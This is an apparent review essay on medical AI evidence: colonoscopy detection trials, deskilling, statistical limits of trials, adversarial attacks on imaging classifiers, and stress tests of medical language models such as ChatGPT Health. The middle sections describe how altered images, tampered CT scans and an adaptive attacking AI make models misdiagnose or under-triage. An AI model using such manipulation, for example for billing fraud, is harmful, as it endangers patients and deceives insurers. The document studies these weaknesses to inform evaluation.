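The software at Stanford could recognise polyps, so researchers looked for an explanation in how people used it. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, told the endoscopists the result and asked them to rate possible reasons. Of the 24, 21 replied, and some were neutral on each point:

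| Possible reason | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The device found few polyps that endoscopists would have missed | 13 | 6 |
| It drew boxes so often that endoscopists ignored them | 7 | 11 |
| Endoscopists made less effort to expose the bowel lining | 6 | 12 |
| The result was a chance outlier | 5 | 11 |
| Endoscopists almost always decided that the marked bumps were not polyps | 4 | 11 |

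The most common explanation for the weak results fits an institution with a high detection rate, but it doesn't account for why Stanford's weaker performers also showed no clear improvement. Among the endoscopists who treated veterans, even those who started with detection rates above 65% improved.

Less careful inspection would be more worrying. The software can mark a polyp only if the camera is pointing at it. An endoscopist who trusts the software might look behind fewer folds, and the polyps missed that way could offset the extra ones the software finds. The endoscopists with the highest detection rates were the most likely to believe this had happened. Zhou also describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy video when the software was on. But before hearing the result, 10 of 21 Stanford endoscopists had said the device made them concentrate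 more on exposing the lining. Examination times didn't change, and nobody measured how much of the lining the camera showed, so it remains untested whether inspection became less careful.

Some evidence supports ignored alerts as an explanation for the weak results. False alarms were the most common complaint in the endoscopists' comments, and 12 endoscopists had turned off the sound. However, half of the surveyed endoscopists who treated veterans also complained of too many false alarms, and detection still rose in that setting.

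The trials' endoscopists may have been unusual too. They knew what the trial was testing and, as Watkins and colleagues point out, were often experienced specialists who also co-wrote the published results. They might have inspected the bowel more carefully when the device was on because they wanted it to succeed or, more plausibly, because they knew the result depended on them. Enthusiasm alone can't explain the difference from Stanford, where most endoscopists were also enthusiastic and 9 of 21 believed the device had improved their performance.

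This explanation can't account for the whole gain in trials. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* lists a double-blind Chinese trial in which detection was still 34% with AI and 28% without. But blinding requires a sham system, and Genin and Grote object that the sham may distract the control group.

Only five endoscopists cited chance as a reason, but it deserves more weight than that. If the true effect at Stanford was the same as among the veterans, a study as imprecise as Stanford's would have failed to detect it about three times in four. The simplest explanation of the evidence is that the effect is modestly smaller in routine use than in trials, and that the smaller studies are quite noisy.

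### Detection when the AI is switched off

A trial that compares colonoscopies with and without AI assumes that those without it show what would happen if the hospital had never bought the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, raised doubts about this assumption. It looked at four centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial. The software was on for some days and off for others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

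Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For colonoscopies done with AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%. Anyone who looked only at that period would have seen a gain of about three points from AI, although detection was lower than before in both groups.

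If the endoscopists really had become worse at working unaided, some published trials may have overstated the AI's benefit by comparing it with a weakened control group. Zhou thinks this claim is hard to support without checking whether each trial's control endoscopists had used AI. A weakened control group is unlikely to explain the veterans' result, because the control facilities had not yet received the devices.

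The Polish study also has serious weaknesses. It did not randomise patients between the two periods. The later patients were younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the association almost unchanged. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients could have differed in ways the records don't show. Busier endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, as one would expect if that starting rate had been partly luck. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

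A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with GI Genius. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced endoscopists did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the increase that remained after GI Genius was removed almost disappeared after adjustment for which endoscopist did each examination. The three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last period, which pushed up the group's average.

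Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on the software while they have it and recover afterwards. That would ease concerns about permanent loss of skill, but it would be less reassuring for a hospital whose system fails for a day.

### Tests that leave out the user

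Stanford, COLO-DETECT and the study of veterans all used GI Genius. An adversarial tester might well have found video frames on which it missed a polyp. But it would miss the polyp on those frames no matter who performed the colonoscopy, so these failures could not have shown that one hospital would benefit less than another. Tests on images could have given a warning in Aberdeen, where a scanner upgrade changed the images, but no comparable change explains the result at Stanford.

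Testing by patient group would not have predicted the difference either. Stanford's patients were similar before and after it introduced the device. Among the veterans, the gain was consistent across sex, race, ethnicity and rural or urban residence, and only somewhat larger in older patients.

Dividing the results by user is more promising, but the evidence so far is inconsistent. In Norway only the inexperienced endoscopists gained, whereas among the veterans the gain didn't depend on the endoscopist's experience. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness does allow the user to vary. Testing this requires real endoscopists examining real patients, which in practice means another trial under ordinary conditions. Preferably, the endoscopists would not have volunteered to promote the device and would not know what result the researchers expect. To detect the effect suspected in Poland,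 the trial should also measure detection without AI before anyone starts using it.

### Cancer, and what guidelines advise

None of these studies shows that the software prevents cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, concludes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,356 people in which detection rose significantly only among those with a positive stool test. The gain came from very small adenomas, and its drawback was more frequent follow-up colonoscopies under US guidelines.

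The most encouraging figures on cancer come from US health records. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a study comparing more than 1.5 million patients examined in 2015–2019 with as many examined in 2022–2025. Cancer appeared 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in 0.21% of the earlier group and 0.11% of the later one. However, the study compared two periods, not patients examined with and without AI, and its lead researcher, Muhammad Ali Butt, calls the result "a temporal association, and not causation". The records also show adenomas in only 1.8% of the earlier group and 3.6% of the later one, far below normal detection rates, so most adenomas must be missing from the records. Patients examined in 2025 could not yet have had 36 months of follow-up, which would lower the later group's cancer rate unless the analysis corrected for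 it.

With so little evidence on cancer, expert bodies have reached different conclusions. A panel of the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software, while *The BMJ* published a recommendation against it, according to The Hospitalist (2025). NICE, which advises Britain's NHS on treatments and technology, was more permissive. Its draft advice, *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs*, proposed letting hospitals use five products while researchers collected evidence for another four years. The final guidance, published in March 2026, recommends six products, according to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026). The Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy devices for all its facilities.

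The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* cites the ACCEPT trial as a test of whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths. ACCEPT could provide the outcome evidence that the earlier trials lack. But at the Polish centres, the same endoscopists work on days with and without AI. If using AI does make them less effective on days without it, the trial will overestimate how much patients benefit compared with those at a hospital that never installed it.

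## Rare failures and deliberate attacks

A trial that counted cancers and deaths would be much better evidence than one that counts polyps. It would still include a limited number of patients, so it could miss rare failures. Enrolling more patients would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't test the software against deliberate attacks, because nobody in the trial would be trying to make it fail.

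### What a trial without a single failure can rule out

Suppose a system could fail in some particular, dangerous way, and investigators see no such failure among n patients. If each patient independently has a chance p of experiencing it, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The investigators can't conclude that p is zero, but they can reject any p that would have made their clean record very unlikely. With the usual 5% cut-off, the largest p they can't reject is the solution of

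(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the n patients in a trial experience a particular kind of event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The AI group in MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, had about 53,000 women. If none of them had experienced the event, the bound would be about 1 in 17,700. At that rate, 100 million screens would produce about 5,700 events, and the trial couldn't rule out either that number or zero. A single event in the trial would raise the bound to about 1 in 11,200. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million patients with no events. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from failure-free driving.

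The rule also assumes that failures affect patients independently, but software failures often affect many patients at once. The scanner upgrade in Aberdeen changed Mia's scores on every machine that received it. For a fault that affects a whole site, the relevant sample size is the number of sites, and MASAI had four. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 0.53, so four trouble-free sites are compatible with a fault that would appear at half of all sites.

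Rare harm is even harder to detect if it also happens without the AI. Suppose a complication affects 1 in 10,000 patients in ordinary care and the AI doubles that rate. With 53,000 patients in each group, investigators would expect about five cases in the control group and eleven in the AI group. The difference would be statistically significant at most a quarter of the time.

Defenders of outcome trials have a good answer to rare failures, but only if the failures happen one at a time and none does enormous harm. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, which would be 140,000 extra cancers in 100 million screens. If the failures the trial didn't observe are missed cancers, 5,700 of them would cancel only 4% of that gain.

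### Why a larger trial says nothing about attacks

The rule of three applies only if future cases come from the same population as the trial's, and an attacker's cases do not. Let a be the share of cases that somebody has tampered with, and T_adv the average effect of the AI on those cases. The average effect in use is then

T_use = (1 − a) × T + a × T_adv

In an ordinary trial, a is zero and the second term disappears, so the results don't depend on T_adv, whether the trial has 500 patients or 50 million. Someone who knows how to produce a failure may be able to do so on demand, even if it occurs naturally in only one image in a billion.

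A clinical trial can't establish that attacks will be rare in practice, though they may well be. The share of cases attacked depends on what attackers stand to gain and how easily they can reach the images. If someone broke into the image archive, that share could rise from zero to most of a hospital's cases in a day.

#### How a small change can flip a classifier

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are equal in size but some are positive and some negative. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the sum has about 50,000 terms. If random noise makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by about √50,000, or 224, times the effect of changing one pixel. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the score the same way, the total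 moves by 50,000 times that effect. That is 224 times as far as with random noise, though the image looks no noisier. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for tiny changes many behave enough like one to be vulnerable.

In a small experiment in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) trained a network to sort chest X-rays into Covid, other pneumonia and normal. It classified 134 of 150 test images correctly. After they changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, it classified 93 correctly. Blurring the altered images to remove the added noise lowered its accuracy further.

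This is weak evidence about products in clinics, because the network was trained on only 600 images. Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that ordinary scanner differences and image compression cause changes of a similar size, so clinical systems may already be failing in this way. That conclusion doesn't follow from size alone, because accidental changes mostly cancel out, as random noise does, and none of the experiments tested random noise of the same size.

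#### Who would gain

Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, identified those who bill for treatment as the main group in health care with a reason to deceive medical AI. American insurers use software to help decide which claims to pay, and some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. A clinic that is paid for each mole it removes could gain by altering a photograph so that the insurer's software classifies a harmless mole as malignant. Text can be vulnerable too. In one of their illustrations, replacing a few phrases in a patient's history with near-synonyms lowers the estimated risk that the patient will misuse opioids.

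In the mole case, the patient has an unnecessary minor operation and the insurer pays for it. An outcome trial that counted deaths would record neither harm, even if the fraud happened during the trial. Attacks are also hard to distinguish from ordinary adaptation. Billing staff who learn which wording gets claims approved, and start using it, are changing the software's inputs in response to its outputs, though few of them would call it an attack.

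An attacker would need access to both the image and the model. In billing fraud, the attacker already has the image, because the attacker is the clinic that sends it. Outsiders might also get access to images. For *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues planted a small device in a hospital, with its permission, and intercepted CT scans. The usual objection, that few people have the access an attacker would need, is therefore weaker for the image than it sounds.

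A better objection is that attackers may lack access to the model. They can sometimes develop an altered image using their own model and use it against another, but this is less reliable. A dishonest clinic also has simpler options, such as sending a photograph of somebody else's mole. Finlayson and colleagues described motives and demonstrated attacks but did not document a case of fraud by this method, so the current size of a is unknown.

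### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

A model can behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs even when nobody is attacking it. D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same kind of network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test data. But copies trained to detect diabetic retinopathy differed much more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and copies trained to classify skin conditions differed in performance on particular skin types.

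A machine learning problem is underspecified when many different models do equally well on the training data and the test. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives an epidemic as one example. Early in an outbreak, the growth in cases depends on the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day give the same early curve as rates of 0.5 and 0.3. But in the standard model, the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of people and the second about 68%. Even a very precise measurement of early growth can't show which epidemic is under way.

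An outcome trial leaves the same kind of tie, because two copies that give the same output for every patient in the trial must have the same T, even if they would treat images from a new scanner differently. The result therefore applies to the copy the investigators used, and a company that retrains its model may get a different copy. Stress tests are an easy way to choose between tied copies, since a developer can run every copy on images from an unfamiliar camera before any patient is involved.

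### Stress tests of medical language models

Anyone who can type a question into a language model can also reword the question, so access is mostly no longer an obstacle. Three sets of tests published in 2026 found serious weaknesses, though the headline percentages need careful reading.

#### Missing and swapped images

In June 2026, a team including the cardiologist Eric Topol published stress tests in *Nature Medicine* of models that read both images and text, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. On 743 illustrated questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 81% with the images and 68% without them. The team then selected questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 38% of these right from the text alone, while guessing would give 20%.

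A model can score well without the image because a patient's history makes some diagnoses more likely than others. A doctor could guess from the history too, so this isn't always a fault, but it means the exam score overstates how well the model reads images. GPT-4o, an older model, often declined to answer when the image was missing. It scored 3% as a result, though declining would be the safer response in a clinic.

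In a more telling test, the team replaced the image with one that supported a different answer and left the text unchanged. A model that relied on the image would have changed its answer to match, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Shuffling only the order of the answers slightly improved GPT-5's accuracy, provided the image was included.

#### An opponent that adapts

In the second set of tests, another AI chose the alterations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested the robustness of 16 models, including o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest dated from June 2025. For each model, the researchers took 100 medical exam questions it had answered correctly. The attacking AI then altered each question in up to five rounds, choosing from six methods after seeing the model's earlier answers.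 For example, it could add irrelevant details, insert an impossible laboratory value, or ask which treatment was *not* the best. It stopped as soon as the model answered incorrectly.

The median model eventually got 94% of these questions wrong. The most robust, o4-mini, got 69% wrong. These figures describe the worst of up to five attempts, which makes them much higher than the failure rate on any one altered question. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in five would be

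1 − (1 − q)⁵

A result of 94% corresponds to a q of about 43%, and 69% to a q of about 21%. The attempts were not independent, because the program learned from each one. But a model that withstands 80% of attempts can still fail on most questions under this rule.

Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Physicians checked 100 questions of each of three kinds and judged 86% to 97% of them valid. The share of faulty questions among the recorded failures could be higher, because a program that searches for wrong answers will also tend to find questions with a wrong answer key. Even so, faulty questions can't plausibly account for most of a 94% failure rate.

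Pan and colleagues also tested the six best models on 192 open-ended health questions, each altered once. They counted a failure when the new answer broke a requirement that the original answer had met, such as telling the patient to go to an emergency department. The failure rate was above 70% for every model. Since the models had only one chance to fail on each question, this is stronger evidence of fragility than the exam result.

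Accidental errors in a model's input seem to do less damage than deliberately chosen ones. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound similar, and deleted words at random. In 151 of 270 comparisons across three models, performance improved or fell by less than 5%, and in 15 it fell by more than half. Deleting words did the most harm, as one would expect, because it removes information that a model can't always recover.

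#### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer health questions from the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each to the product in 16 versions, producing 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned somebody else's opinion of the symptoms. The product ran on the model gpt-5-mini thinking at the time.

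In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the physicians' standard was to go to an emergency department at once. Rating a case as less urgent than it is is called under-triage.

The 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because nobody chose the cases to match what users ask.

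The results on suicide risk are more disturbing. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and history. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none of the 16. A simple stress test found this fault, which an average over many users could easily hide.

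In borderline cases, the recommended urgency also shifted more often when a friend's or relative's reassurance was mentioned, in 13% of responses rather than 3%. When Pan and colleagues had a program choose one biasing sentence to suit each question, models changed their answers 81% of the time. The two studies used different models and questions, and Pan's team had selected questions likely to reveal bias, but much of the difference probably comes from tailoring the sentence to each question.

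### Are the test cases too artificial?

Real patients don't write tidy case descriptions or ask for an answer of A, B, C or D. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this makes their test conservative, since real users leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They ran one version of each of the same 60 cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on how they asked and how the models had to answer:

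| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text error was an answer that the language-model judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". The advice was often more urgent than that label. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The test ended before the patient could reply. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers, mostly to difficult cases, rated 20 as safe.

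The format objection is therefore largely right about the 52%. It doesn't explain the asthma case without test results, which the newer models usually under-triaged in every format. Those errors may reflect a real weakness or a disputed standard. The reviewing physician did not think a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to an emergency department, while Ramaswamy's team thought no experienced clinician would delay. The objection also doesn't address the missing crisis banner, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models and not ChatGPT Health, where the banner appears.

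### Are the tested models out of date?

The newer models' 17% is the closest comparison with ChatGPT Health under the original format. ChatGPT Health made one error in four answers on the same four versions of the emergency cases, but four answers are too few to show whether the newer models were better.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 comparison on respiratory questions, covers newer systems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. These rates are much lower than 52%, but the cases were different, and even an 8% error rate would matter in a product with millions of users.

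None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Pan's team tested models that are now at least a year and a half old, so 94% should not be quoted as the failure rate of a current system. But the age of the results is not evidence that the weakness has gone. The team's attacking program can generate new questions for each model, so repeating the test on current models would be fairly easy.

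### Would a clinician catch the mistake?

People often use ChatGPT Health without a clinician, so the patient would have to notice the error. A chatbot's own confidence rating is nearly useless as a warning. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, but also in almost 96% of all rated answers.

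The objection is stronger for medical images. Noise crafted to mislead software doesn't mislead a radiologist, who sees an ordinary mammogram and should read it as usual. But the software's score may determine how many radiologists read the image. Under MASAI's rules, an attack that lowered a mammogram's score from 10 would also have left it with one reader instead of two.

Attackers can also change what a medical image shows. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* used a generative model to alter the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The software then misclassified 69% of the cases it had previously classified correctly. Five radiologists tried to spot the fakes and identified between 29% and 71% of them. When Mirsky and colleagues added or removed lung cancers in CT scans, three radiologists who had not been told about the tampering nearly always accepted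 the altered scans as real.

Hospitals could measure this protection by planting known failures among stored test cases and having clinicians read them with the software, which would put no patients at risk. If the clinicians caught all of 100 independent planted failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the share they miss. That bound would apply only to the kinds of failures planted, and clinicians who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

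## What robustness and subgroup tests leave unknown about patients

A system could be equally accurate on every scanner and in every group of patients, withstand every attack, and still not improve anyone's health. Tests of the software examine its output, which affects patients only through what people do next. A clinician has to notice the output, believe it, and change a treatment decision because of it. The patient then has to get the treatment, and it has to work. Genin and Grote therefore consider diagnostic accuracy a surrogate endpoint whose relation to patients' outcomes is often unclear.

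### From output to outcome

Imagine software that correctly flags 100 cases of a serious disease that clinicians would have missed. With invented but plausible numbers, the benefit might shrink like this:

| Step | Share that continues | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a case clinicians would have missed | | 100 |
| The clinician accepts the flag | 60% | 60 |
| The decision about treatment changes | 75% | 45 |
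| The patient gets the treatment in time | 80% | 36 |
| The treatment prevents serious harm | 1 in 12 | 3 |

The shares multiply, so one weak step can remove most of the benefit. If the treatment were unavailable, nobody would benefit, no matter how accurate the software was.

False alarms pass through similar steps. Suppose the software also flags 2,000 healthy people. Clinicians dismiss 90% of these flags and send the other 200 people for an invasive test, which seriously injures 2% of them. The software then harms four people and helps three. Subgroup and stress tests might not reveal this harm, because it can occur even when the software is equally accurate across groups and scanners.

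If clinicians accepted 90% of the correct flags instead of 60%, 4.5 patients would benefit on average, and the same software would do slightly more good than harm.

### Computer-aided mammography before modern AI

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether each one needed follow-up. Early evidence for it came from laboratory studies, which measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

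The results in practice were disappointing. At seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Cancer detection barely rose, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, recalls rose slightly and sensitivity did not change.

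*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. The comparison was similar across ages and breast densities, so the software treated these groups equally but did not help any of them.

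Lehman and colleagues explain how a program that marks cancers correctly could make so little difference. On the most optimistic estimate, it would lead radiologists to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. Radiologists would have to act on the one useful mark while dismissing thousands of others.

Some radiologists may also have been reassured when the software marked nothing. Among the 107 who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and nobody had randomised the mammograms. But a large benefit would be hard to miss in more than 600,000 examinations.

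These figures are weak evidence about current software. In the MASAI trial, for instance, radiologists found more cancers with AI and raised no more false alarms. But the older programs are a precedent for authorising software because it can mark cancers, before anyone knows whether radiologists will find more cancers with its help.

### A cataract program that lost to consultants

CC-Cruiser, a Chinese program for diagnosing childhood cataracts, did about as well as individual ophthalmologists in early validation, which included a small clinical trial at several hospitals. A randomised trial at five eye clinics then assigned 350 children to a diagnosis by either the program or a senior consultant. The program was less accurate than the consultants. Its diagnoses were correct 87.4% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the consultants, and its treatment recommendations were correct 70.8% of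 the time, compared with 96.7%.

The most likely explanation is distribution shift. According to *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection*, all 886 images used to train CC-Cruiser came from one centre. The children photographed later at four other clinics were also about two years older on average. Testing CC-Cruiser on images from those clinics might well have revealed the problem without a trial.

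This case is weaker evidence against accuracy tests than it first appears. The program was less accurate than consultants in those clinics, so the trial doesn't show what would have happened if the program had stayed accurate. The trial also didn't measure the children's eyesight.

### What doctors do with a model's advice

Accurate advice can also fail to change a doctor's mind. The GPT-4 trial had 50 doctors, and those with access to the model scored only slightly better than those without it, although the model alone scored far better than either group. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 4 points worse with the model to 8 points better. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez points out that nobody tested these explanations.

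Other doctors gained more in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 64% of the time.

Citations had a large association with whether physicians followed the advice. If a physician judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, the chance of adopting correct advice was 77%, compared with 34% otherwise. But the chance of resisting wrong advice was only 35%, compared with 92%. If the citations caused these differences, they would add 43 points when the model was right and cost 57 when it was wrong. Among disagreements in which either the physician or the model was right, the model would have to be right more than 57% of the time for citations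 to help. (The causal assumption is doubtful, because answers with good citations may also have concerned easier questions.)

People who know less about a subject may gain the most from a model, so the same model could help students greatly but be of little use to specialists. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

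Members of the public have the added difficulty of deciding what to tell the model. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a test that gave ChatGPT incomplete descriptions like those people might type when diagnosing themselves. Expert and lay evaluators both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The test did not measure whether anyone came to harm, but a model's score on complete, well-written cases is a poor guide to how it will do with incomplete ones.

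### Accurate predictions that harm patients

When software predicts what will happen to a patient, acting on the prediction can help make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer.

A hospital gives the treatment to all such patients but wants to give it to fewer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a worse outlook. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Suppose it does nothing for slow-growing ones, and that the hospital has 100 patients of each kind:

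| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, still treated | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours, no longer treated | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The model's predictions of 60% and 40% exactly matched the hospital's records in both groups, but using the predictions led to 20 more deaths within six months.

The usual check on the model would make it look better than before. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, the figures are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths:

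(0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71

A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 100 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk patients, and doctors give them a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25. The model's AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups now have more similar risks. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and might discard the one that prevented heart attacks.

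Checking calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual rates, would reveal that something had changed, because the radiotherapy model would still predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays calibrated after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either patients got the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment had no effect. A model that helps patients must therefore become miscalibrated. If nothing else has changed, the direction of the miscalibration helps distinguish benefit from harm, since fewer heart attacks than predicted is a good sign and fewer survivors than predicted is a bad one.

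They also suggest that this could change how we interpret results such as the low AUC of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, because successful treatment can make a model look inaccurate. A silent run avoids this ambiguity because no doctor sees the predictions.

The proof covers a simple situation, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a treatment that either everyone or no one received before. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, and an oncologist who knew that fast-growing tumours respond well might object to the policy. But doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can use a model, then comparing outcomes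 between the two groups' patients.

### Language models in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

A trial in Kenya did almost exactly that. Penda Health runs a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. Its software, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the consultation, and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice on diagnosis and treatment. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers.

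The officers with the software wrote better notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. The ratings for diagnosis improved by a similar amount.

Patients did not clearly do better with AI Consult. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the software's favour (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

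The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without. If treatment failed more often at clinics with more AI patients, the raw rates would make the software look worse than it was.

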